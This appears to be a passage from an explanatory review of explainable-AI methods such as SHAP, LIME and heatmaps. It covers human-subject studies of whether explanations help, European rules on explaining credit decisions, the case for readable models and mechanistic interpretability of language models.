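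The type of model also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP values across 24 data sets for models that assigned the same labels. In 35% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. SHAP values were mostly similar among tree-based models but much less so between tree-based and linear models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the feature's distance from its average, whatever the values of the other features, so it cannot reflect an interaction that a tree has learned.

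SHAP may still have explained every model correctly. It explains a model's predicted probability, and two models can label the same applicant "high risk" with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, so their explanations can differ. Even models that make the same predictions for every real applicant can use different columns, such as annual income in one and monthly income in the other. An explanation that gave both columns equal credit would be wrong for both models.

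Explanations of different models therefore often differ because the models do, but the differences still matter to Ana. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one model chosen arbitrarily from equally good ones. It cites a finding by Pawelczyk and colleagues that a counterfactual recommendation based on one model can fail for another that is equally valid. The bank may refuse Ana again even after she raises her income as advised, if it has retrained its model in the meantime. A model's builder can also make the model's explanations look harmless, so they are weak evidence in an audit.

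Anyone using a model to learn about the world can treat disagreement between explanations as a warning. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, where the true importance of each feature was known, the SHAP rankings of equally accurate models came closer to the true order the more they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.79). Agreement between the models' predictions barely correlated with closeness to the true order (0.09). Agreement between explanations also correlated much less strongly with whether SHAP had the direction of an effect right (0.33). A researcher who trains ten good models and finds the same ranking in all of them has some reason to believe the order of importance, but needs separate evidence that raising a feature raises the outcome.

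## Experiments with people

An explanation can match the model and agree with every other explanation of it without helping the person who reads it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, such as predicting what a model will do or deciding whether to follow its advice, and compare those who see explanations with those who don't. The experiments with people in the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP did not include this comparison.

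### The first tests of LIME and SHAP

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

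After seeing the explanations, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But no control group saw the pictures twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again may have made some students reconsider. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so it couldn't rule out that the explanations would make people suspicious of any model. The rise in mentions of snow is better evidence, because general suspicion wouldn't explain why students mentioned snow in particular.

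In another experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with a second one trained on a cleaned version of the messages. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers saw both classifiers' explanations of six messages and said which classifier would do better in the real world. There were 100 workers for each combination of an explanation method and a way of choosing the messages.

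Workers were good at picking the better classifier in every condition, and they did best with LIME explanations of messages selected by SP-LIME. But all of them saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have chosen correctly from the messages and predictions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the workers only with a hypothetical user who chooses by held-out accuracy and therefore picks the worse classifier.

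Their third experiment had a more objective outcome, the classifier's accuracy on the web pages. The workers never saw these pages, so neither suspicion nor a repeated question could raise it. Ten workers read LIME's explanations of ten messages and marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words, once for each worker. Five more workers did the same for each new classifier, and another round produced 250 final classifiers. Three workers in turn shaped each of these, spending a total of just under 11 minutes on it. Accuracy rose, but no group marked words without explanations, for instance from a list of the most common ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from LIME.

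Lundberg and Lee asked whether SHAP divides credit the way people do. In one story, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and win $5 because only the best result counts. Fifty-two people decided how to divide the money among the men.

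The Shapley values for the symptoms are 1 each, the average of the 5 a symptom adds if it comes first and the 3 it subtracts if it comes second. For the prize they are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the two best men could have won the first $4, so they share it, and the last dollar goes to the winner. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT. However, the participants already knew the rule behind each score, and nobody used a SHAP explanation to learn about an unfamiliar model. Dividing a prize also prompts people to think about fairness, which Shapley's formula was designed for. The result shows that SHAP fits common ideas of fair credit in two small cases, but not that it helps people understand a model.

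### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output for a new case. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this idea to test LIME, Anchors and three other kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

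In one version of the test, students studied 16 cases with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and made the predictions again. In the other version, they predicted how the model would respond to an altered case, first without and then with an explanation of its original answer. The model was wrong on half the cases, so students could not succeed by working out the right answer themselves.

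On the personal records, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. The other methods raised it by 0.3 to 5.3 points, all within their margins of error. No method clearly helped on the film reviews, where LIME raised accuracy by 1.0 point. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by version of the test instead, one other method clearly helped. It showed students a similar case that the model had learned, and it raised their accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 comparisons therefore gave clear results, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if no explanation helped. But the margins are so wide that some of the other methods may have a real benefit that a study of 32 students could not detect.

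One of the film reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail. The model rated the review as positive, and Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as the rule. Students had to predict whether the rating would change when that word and two others were replaced. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the altered version. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right, and no method improved on their earlier answers.

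The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. On the film reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. A combination of all the methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy.

If explanations fail because they are unfaithful, showing people the model itself should work better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 crowd workers. The workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, which describe a linear model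 exactly and are therefore a faithful explanation of it. Others saw only its predictions.

Workers who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely, although accepting its prices for ordinary apartments would have reduced their errors. The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it did not account for how unusual that combination is. Workers who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than workers who could not, both in the first experiment and in a second with prices closer to the American median.

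The third experiment measured how far people move towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Workers who saw the simple model's weights did not differ meaningfully from workers who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. But those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, apparently because they made their own estimates first.

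In the fourth experiment, some workers read a note pointing out the odd layout, and the harm from seeing the weights almost disappeared. The extra numbers therefore probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, workers who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. LIME and SHAP present similar lists of numbers, so they may distract people in the same way, but these experiments did not test them.

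### What people learn from heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky and wolf test and added the missing controls. One group saw no explanations. Another saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching parts of a picture and ignores the classifier, in case any map makes people pay more attention. Each person took part in only one condition, whereas Hase and Bansal's students always worked first without explanations and then with them, so some of their improvement could have come from practice.

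In each of three rounds, crowd workers studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues ran the same test on two families of leaves that are hard for a layperson to tell apart, and on kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. After screening out careless participants, they had about 240 people for each pair, or 30 per condition. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

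| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient × input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people predict the husky classifier's output. The unrelated maps did not, so extra attention cannot explain the gain. This result supports Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that explanations can expose a background shortcut, although LIME was not one of the six methods tested. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave smaller but clear gains on the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

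Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which regions of an image a network uses, but not which features of those regions. A heatmap that highlights snow is enough to reveal the shortcut, but one that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network uses their size, shape or colour, and both species have ears. The team measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that heatmaps were less useful the more alike the regions were. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways.

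In 2021, Giang Nguyen and colleagues had people work with an image classifier and found heatmaps no more helpful than similar photographs from the training set. On dog breeds, which can be hard to tell apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

In both studies, automated scores failed to predict how well people would do with the heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues scored heatmaps by how closely they matched the object positions people had marked. Colin and colleagues used a faithfulness score based on deleting pixels, and some of the least useful methods scored best on the huskies and the leaves. This may mean that faithfulness matters little to users, but deletion scores are themselves flawed.

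### Whether more correct explanations help

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of correctness directly, using made-up data and a made-up AI. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at wavy lines that each contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band showed where the supposed AI had found its evidence.

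For one group, the band covered the peak or valley exactly. For the other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, where guessing would be right half the time. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the pattern correctly |
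|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse at 70% correctness than at 100%, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The gap between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. If this pattern holds for real methods, slightly improving a poor explanation may not help users. The study had no group without a band, but the results at 70% and 55% were so close to guessing that those explanations were probably little more useful than having none.

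Many people could not reliably predict the answers even when the explanations were perfectly correct. In the group with 100% overlap, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, but only 12 of them could describe the pattern. Many of the others scored close to chance. People also overestimated what they had learned. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100% overlap.

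The experiment's precision depends on an artificial setup. Its errors are all shifts of a single band, whereas a real heatmap may be noisy or miss several regions at once. Participants also could not draw on prior knowledge, which can protect people from bad explanations. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier bird-identification study in which wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially that of non-experts.

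### Deciding with a model's help

A loan officer who sees an explanation of Ana's score needs to decide whether she will repay, not predict the model's output. That includes noticing when the model is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal (not the Bansal of Hase and Bansal) and colleagues tested this kind of teamwork on three tasks, including law-school admission questions, on which people and an AI were about equally accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendations did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

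Such uncritical acceptance can look like a benefit if the AI is more accurate than its users. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and explanations make people accept another 10% of its right answers and another 10% of its wrong ones. They then get eight more cases right and two more wrong, so their score rises by six, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Bansal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone beat both the people and the team.

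Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a similar test under conditions closer to real work. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases of possible fraud, credit risk and other risks. Each case came with either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, which differed in how they filled in missing features.

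None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are quite uncertain. For conditional Shapley values, the estimated change in the odds of a correct decision was almost zero, with a margin of error from about 30% lower to 40% higher. An analyst who is right 80% of the time without explanations could therefore be right anywhere from about 74% to 85% of the time with them, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

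The analysts did become more confident, most of all with two of the eight variants. Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and a variant based on counterfactuals raised them by 55%. The explanations came from a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly, and it was least accurate for these two variants. Its top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% of the time for the counterfactual variant, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six.

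Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. They infer this from analysts' confidence rising while their accuracy stayed flat. Those results are consistent with automation bias but don't prove it, because the study didn't count how often analysts accepted wrong scores. It also found that automated measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations analysts found clear. Explanations with an all-zero baseline did best on a deletion test, but analysts rated them the most confusing.

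Technical training does not prevent over-reliance either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more as they looked for common problems in data and models using SHAP plots and a type of model designed to be readable. Although the tools were written for data scientists, many trusted them too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

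### Where explanations helped and where they didn't

The table sets the experiments that had a comparison without explanations side by side.

| Experiment | People | Task | Information shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, huskies | crowd workers | predict a biased classifier | heatmap | clear gain with three of six methods |
| Hase and Bansal, personal records | undergraduates | predict an income model | LIME weights | gain of 11 points |
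| Colin and colleagues, foxes | crowd workers | predict an error-prone classifier | heatmap | no gain |
| Hase and Bansal, film reviews | undergraduates | predict a review model | LIME weights | no clear gain |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | crowd workers | predict a model and estimate prices | the model's own weights | better at predicting a simple model, worse at correcting a large error |
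| Gagan Bansal and colleagues | lay people | answer questions with an AI | reasons for the AI's answer | no gain beyond the AI's advice |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | fraud analysts and others | judge risky cases | Shapley values | no clear gain in accuracy, more confidence |

The clear gains all came when people had to predict the model's output. This makes sense, because an explanation describes the model, and people need other knowledge to judge whether the model is right. The workers who removed words from the newsgroup classifier had such knowledge, since anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A fraud analyst who learns that the size of a payment raised the score may have no way to tell whether it should have. Explanations can still improve decisions sometimes, and Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the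 model.

Familiarity with the particular clue an explanation shows seems to matter more than general expertise. Crowd workers learned from heatmaps of huskies, where the clue was snow, which everyone recognises. Professional analysts were not clearly more accurate with Shapley values, and data scientists misread SHAP plots.

Explanations also seem to help more when the same features recur across cases. A classifier can rely on snow in one husky photograph after another, and a model of personal records uses the same few columns for everyone, so people can apply what they learn from one case to the next. Each film review has its own words, so learning that "bittersweet" mattered in one is little help with another. This may be why LIME helped with the records and not with the reviews, although Hase and Bansal did not test this possibility.

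Even a visible, recurring clue may not be enough for people who aren't looking for a fault. When Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in image classifiers, participants who had not been warned gave the faulty networks middling ratings instead of rejecting them. In the husky experiments, by contrast, the questions or the task prompted people to work out how the classifier told the animals apart.

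### How rarely researchers test people

Most explanation methods have never been tested on people, but estimates of how many have been tested vary widely. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of research articles, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts included phrases such as "user test" or "human evaluation", and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested an explanation on people.

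Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 22% included a user study. That share stayed at around a fifth throughout, while the share of papers that relied only on examples chosen by their authors declined.

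The gap exists mainly because Nauta and colleagues looked for user studies by reading the main text of every paper, whereas Suh and colleagues read only the papers that their search had picked out. Their list of search phrases did not include "user study", the most obvious name for such an experiment. The abstract by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mentions experiments with 3,800 participants but contains none of the required phrases, so the search would have missed it.

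The two teams also counted different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that proposed a method, from conferences where reviewers may expect thorough evaluation. The larger collection covers any paper that mentions explainable AI in its title or abstract, which can include a hospital study that applies SHAP to its own model and has no new method to test.

Suh and colleagues found user studies in 0.7% of papers, and argue that even if their search missed nine out of ten such studies, the true figure would be only 7%. But they did not check a sample of the 18,001 papers that the search excluded, so they cannot say how many it missed. The 0.7% is best read as a minimum for the whole literature, and the 22% as an estimate for new methods at leading conferences.

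Both figures count weak studies along with strong ones. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many measured little more than whether participants found the explanation explainable. Few studies involve the people who would use the explanations at work. In Nauta and colleagues' collection of 312 papers, 23% of those with user studies, or about 16 papers, recruited experts in the subject.

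## What use, law and later research show

Researchers have published far more explanation methods than most surveys still discuss. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, collected 30 surveys published since 2022 that together cover more than 100 algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appear in fewer than five surveys, and 91% in fewer than ten.

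Using ten surveys as their threshold, they then scored ten methods. Five of these are SHAP, LIME, Anchors, partial dependence and individual conditional expectation. The sixth is the surrogate decision tree, a family that includes TREPAN. RuleFit combines rules taken from many trees with a linear model, and RuleSHAP is a variant that uses SHAP values to weight the rules. DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals at once. CEM searches for the smallest set of features that must be present, or absent, for the prediction to hold.

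Sovrano and colleagues considered only model-agnostic methods, so their count excludes Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The count also measures what survey authors write about, and surveys can keep covering a method long after people stop using it.

### Who uses the survivors

A few methods stand out in both citations and software. By the end of 2024, the papers that introduced LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM each had more than 15,000 citations on Google Scholar. On GitHub, where programmers share code, the SHAP package had more than 20,000 stars and the LIME package more than 11,000. Users star a project to bookmark it, so star counts measure interest better than use.

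In 2020 Umang Bhatt and colleagues published a study of how organisations use explanations, based on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Among the organisations that used explanations, feature importance was the most common kind and Shapley values were the most common way to compute it. Most of the explanations went to engineers who were debugging their own models, and few reached the people affected by the decisions.

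Scientists who work with images rely more on heatmaps. In 2022, Bas van der Velden and colleagues reviewed 223 papers on explaining deep networks for medical images. Most of the explanations were visual, and many came from class activation mapping or Grad-CAM.

### Why popularity is weak evidence

SHAP is free and easy to install, and on tree-based models it is fast. XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for such models, return SHAP values if the user changes one setting. The built-in calculation is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which can give different attributions to two models with identical outputs. Many users therefore get this version by default, without choosing it over the interventional one.

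Habit also affects which methods people use. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners often don't know the alternatives or struggle to tell them apart, and so "end up using industry standards such as SHAP". Reviewers of scientific papers probably reinforce the habit, since a familiar plot needs less justification than an unfamiliar one.

A widely used tool can also have an obvious fault for years. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) produced SHAP and LIME plots for texts in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, which run from right to left. A text-recognition program that read 200 feature words per language from the default plots got 82% to 98% of the characters wrong, because the plotting software reversed the words and broke up joined letters. A workaround common among programmers raised the error for Urdu to 99.8%.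 The attributions were correct, but a reader could not tell which word each one belonged to.

The classifiers in that study were logistic regressions on word frequencies. People can read the weights of such a model directly, so they hardly need SHAP or LIME to explain it.

### Two faults that heatmaps exposed

Explanations have uncovered real faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and SHAP co-inventor Su-In Lee trained and tested networks of this kind. On X-rays from the same sources as the training data, the networks scored a randomly chosen infected patient above an uninfected one about 99% of the time. On X-rays from other hospitals, the figure was below 80%.

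To look for the cause of the drop in accuracy, the researchers made heatmaps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Besides the lungs, the maps highlighted the edges of the images, the patients' shoulders and the small letters that radiographers add to mark left and right, which suggested that the networks were relying on these features too. When the researchers swapped the letters between X-rays, the networks' outputs changed.

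Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a similar case in 2019. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation to an older classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. For pictures of horses, the relevance often fell on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Deleting the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier detect a horse.

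Both shortcuts were visible marks that appeared in many pictures, and heatmaps expose such marks best. Both teams also confirmed the fault by editing images and running the model again. The highlighted letters alone would have been weak evidence, since Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a tag the network does not use.

### An explanation that probably misled

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. The formula is secret, so ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. After adjusting for age, criminal history and later offences, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The regression was a surrogate model for COMPAS, and many readers concluded from it that COMPAS itself responded to race.

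Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, re-examined the data with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker. They found that the score falls with age along a curve. ProPublica's regression did not capture this curve because it sorted defendants into three broad age groups. Once they allowed for the curve, COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

Suppose, for example, that a score depends only on age and falls by one point a year, from 10 at age 18 to 4 at age 24. If Black defendants under 25 are 20 years old on average and white defendants under 25 are 22, their average scores are 8 and 6. A surrogate that records age only as "under 25" will attribute the two-point gap to race.

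Rudin's team could not prove what COMPAS computes either, because they had no access to the formula. Their reanalysis also does not affect ProPublica's other main finding, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more often rated high-risk. But it shows that a surrogate can approximate a score fairly well and still give the wrong reason for it.

### What European law requires

Three European laws give people a right to some explanation of an automated decision.

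| Law | Decisions covered | What a person can ask for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 | fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | credit assessments that involve automated processing | a clear explanation, human intervention and a review | applies since 20 November 2026 |
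| AI Act, Article 86 | decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | unclear until December 2027 |

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the data-protection regulation contained a right to an explanation. Two rulings largely settled the question. A briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes the first, a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so an agency can't avoid the rules by pointing out that the lender made the final decision.

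The second ruling concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not adequately explain the assessment to her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling the person how much different data would have changed the result.

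A firm that considers part of this information a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

The Consumer Credit Directive covers more decisions than the data-protection right. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the data-protection right requires a decision made solely by automated means, while the directive requires only that automated processing was involved. If Ana lived in the European Union and a loan officer had reviewed her score before refusing her, she could still ask for an explanation under the directive.

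### The uncertain status of Article 86

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which now applies from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring, recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

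The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation already exists on paper. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

Many systems may remain exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed chapter takes effect comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps its current scoring system could therefore owe Ana nothing under Article 86, even in 2028, though the other two laws would still apply.

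### Whether attribution scores meet the duty

Sovrano and colleagues tried to rate the methods against the AI Act. For Article 86 they required explanations to be faithful, robust and short. They marked each method from 1 to 5 on several properties, starting from a draft by ChatGPT that they then revised, and averaged the results for the three requirements. SHAP came first:

(1.0 for faithfulness + 0.8 for robustness + 0.6 for brevity) / 3 = 0.80

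Anchors scored 0.68 and RuleSHAP 0.67. By the same formula, DiCE also scores 0.67 and LIME 0.40.

SHAP's lead depends on full marks of 5 on two faithfulness criteria, not crediting features without influence and not missing features with influence. These marks are too generous, because conditional Shapley values can credit unused features and a relevant feature can score zero. If both marks were 3, SHAP's total would be 0.67 and its lead would disappear. Sovrano and colleagues tested how the ranking changes with different legal weights, but not with different marks. They stress that a high score does not prove compliance.

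The Court of Justice's wording is a better test than a ranking. Its first requirement is an explanation of which data the firm used and how. Marginal Shapley values can partly meet this requirement because they give zero to an entry that the model ignores. If Ana learns that her debts counted for minus 25 points, she can check whether the bank recorded them correctly. Conditional Shapley values are unsuitable for this purpose, and LIME is a poor choice unless the bank draws enough samples for repeated runs to agree.

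The court also mentioned information about how far different data would have changed the result, which attribution scores cannot provide. For instance, the plus 5 points Ana got for income don't predict the effect of a raise. Counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for this situation, do provide that information, and the bank can verify each one by running the model again. A low mark for stability, such as the 1 out of 5 that Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, matters less here, because two different counterfactuals can both be true.

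A lender can abuse counterfactual explanations. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected woman she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. All of this is true, but the bank leaves out that the model would also have accepted her if she were a man. They also note that a counterfactual can reveal a bank's income threshold, which the bank may regard as a trade secret.

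Even an accurate explanation may not help someone challenge a decision. SmarterArticles reports on several legal and technical papers from 2026 that reach this conclusion, and one of them calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Ana can learn from an explanation that her short time in her job lowered her score by 12 points. To argue that 12 points is too many, she would need evidence about how people new to their jobs repay, which no explanation of the model contains.

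### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that when much depends on a decision, developers should use models that people can read rather than explain black boxes. Her argument rests on two premises.

The first is that explanations of black boxes are necessarily wrong in places. If an explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones those are.

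The second premise is that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or income. Rudin's example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 facts about a defendant.

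She also gives the Rashomon effect as a general reason to expect such models to exist. The more models fit the data about equally well, the more likely one of them is simple.

There is good evidence from medicine and credit that readable models can be about as accurate as black boxes. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Their model added up one curve for each feature and a few two-feature terms, so a doctor could inspect every part of it, see the asthma effect and remove it by editing one term. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain a black-box model of loan repayment. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model that was about as accurate as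 the best black boxes they had tried.

The premise does not hold for every table of numbers. In Breiman's letter-recognition test, a single tree made more than three times as many errors as a forest, although each letter was described by only 16 measurements. Those measurements meant little to a human reader, so this is a borderline case for Rudin's claim. Small readable models have generally been much less accurate on photographs and text, whose raw features are pixels and words.

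Her first premise is convincing against surrogates, such as ProPublica's regression, but weaker against other explanations. A counterfactual makes one statement about what the model would do, rather than imitating the model, and that statement can be exactly right.

Another objection is that people may not benefit from a readable model. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a linear model's weights were worse at catching its largest error. Readable models probably help most when experts have time to study them before anyone uses them, as doctors could with the pneumonia model. Rudin also conceded that readable models can take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies profit from keeping models secret.

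For a decision like Ana's, these objections do not outweigh the argument. A bank's data has named columns, so the bank can train a readable model alongside the black box and compare their accuracy. If the two are about equally accurate, the bank can use the readable model and doesn't need to approximate the reasons for its decisions. Developers of language models don't have this option, because no small readable model can do the same work.

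### Tracing computations inside language models

Researchers who study language models have therefore turned to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps of a network's computation from its weights and activations. A mechanistic explanation is meant to describe what the network did with a word, while an attribution score only indicates how much the word mattered.

The basic experiment is activation patching, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicted "Seattle". The researchers then added noise to the internal values for "Space Needle", and the prediction failed. They kept the noise but restored the original activations at one place in the network at a time. If restoring an activation brought "Seattle" back, that activation must have carried the relevant information.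 The strongest effects were in the middle layers, at the last part of the name.

Patching can correctly locate a fact in a model without showing where best to change it. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where patching located a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit.

Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these responses, though random controls have cast doubt on how their features are scored. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a related tool to trace how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Texas" became active first, and these supported "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This change is direct evidence of an intermediate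 step, which a heatmap over the words of the prompt could not provide.

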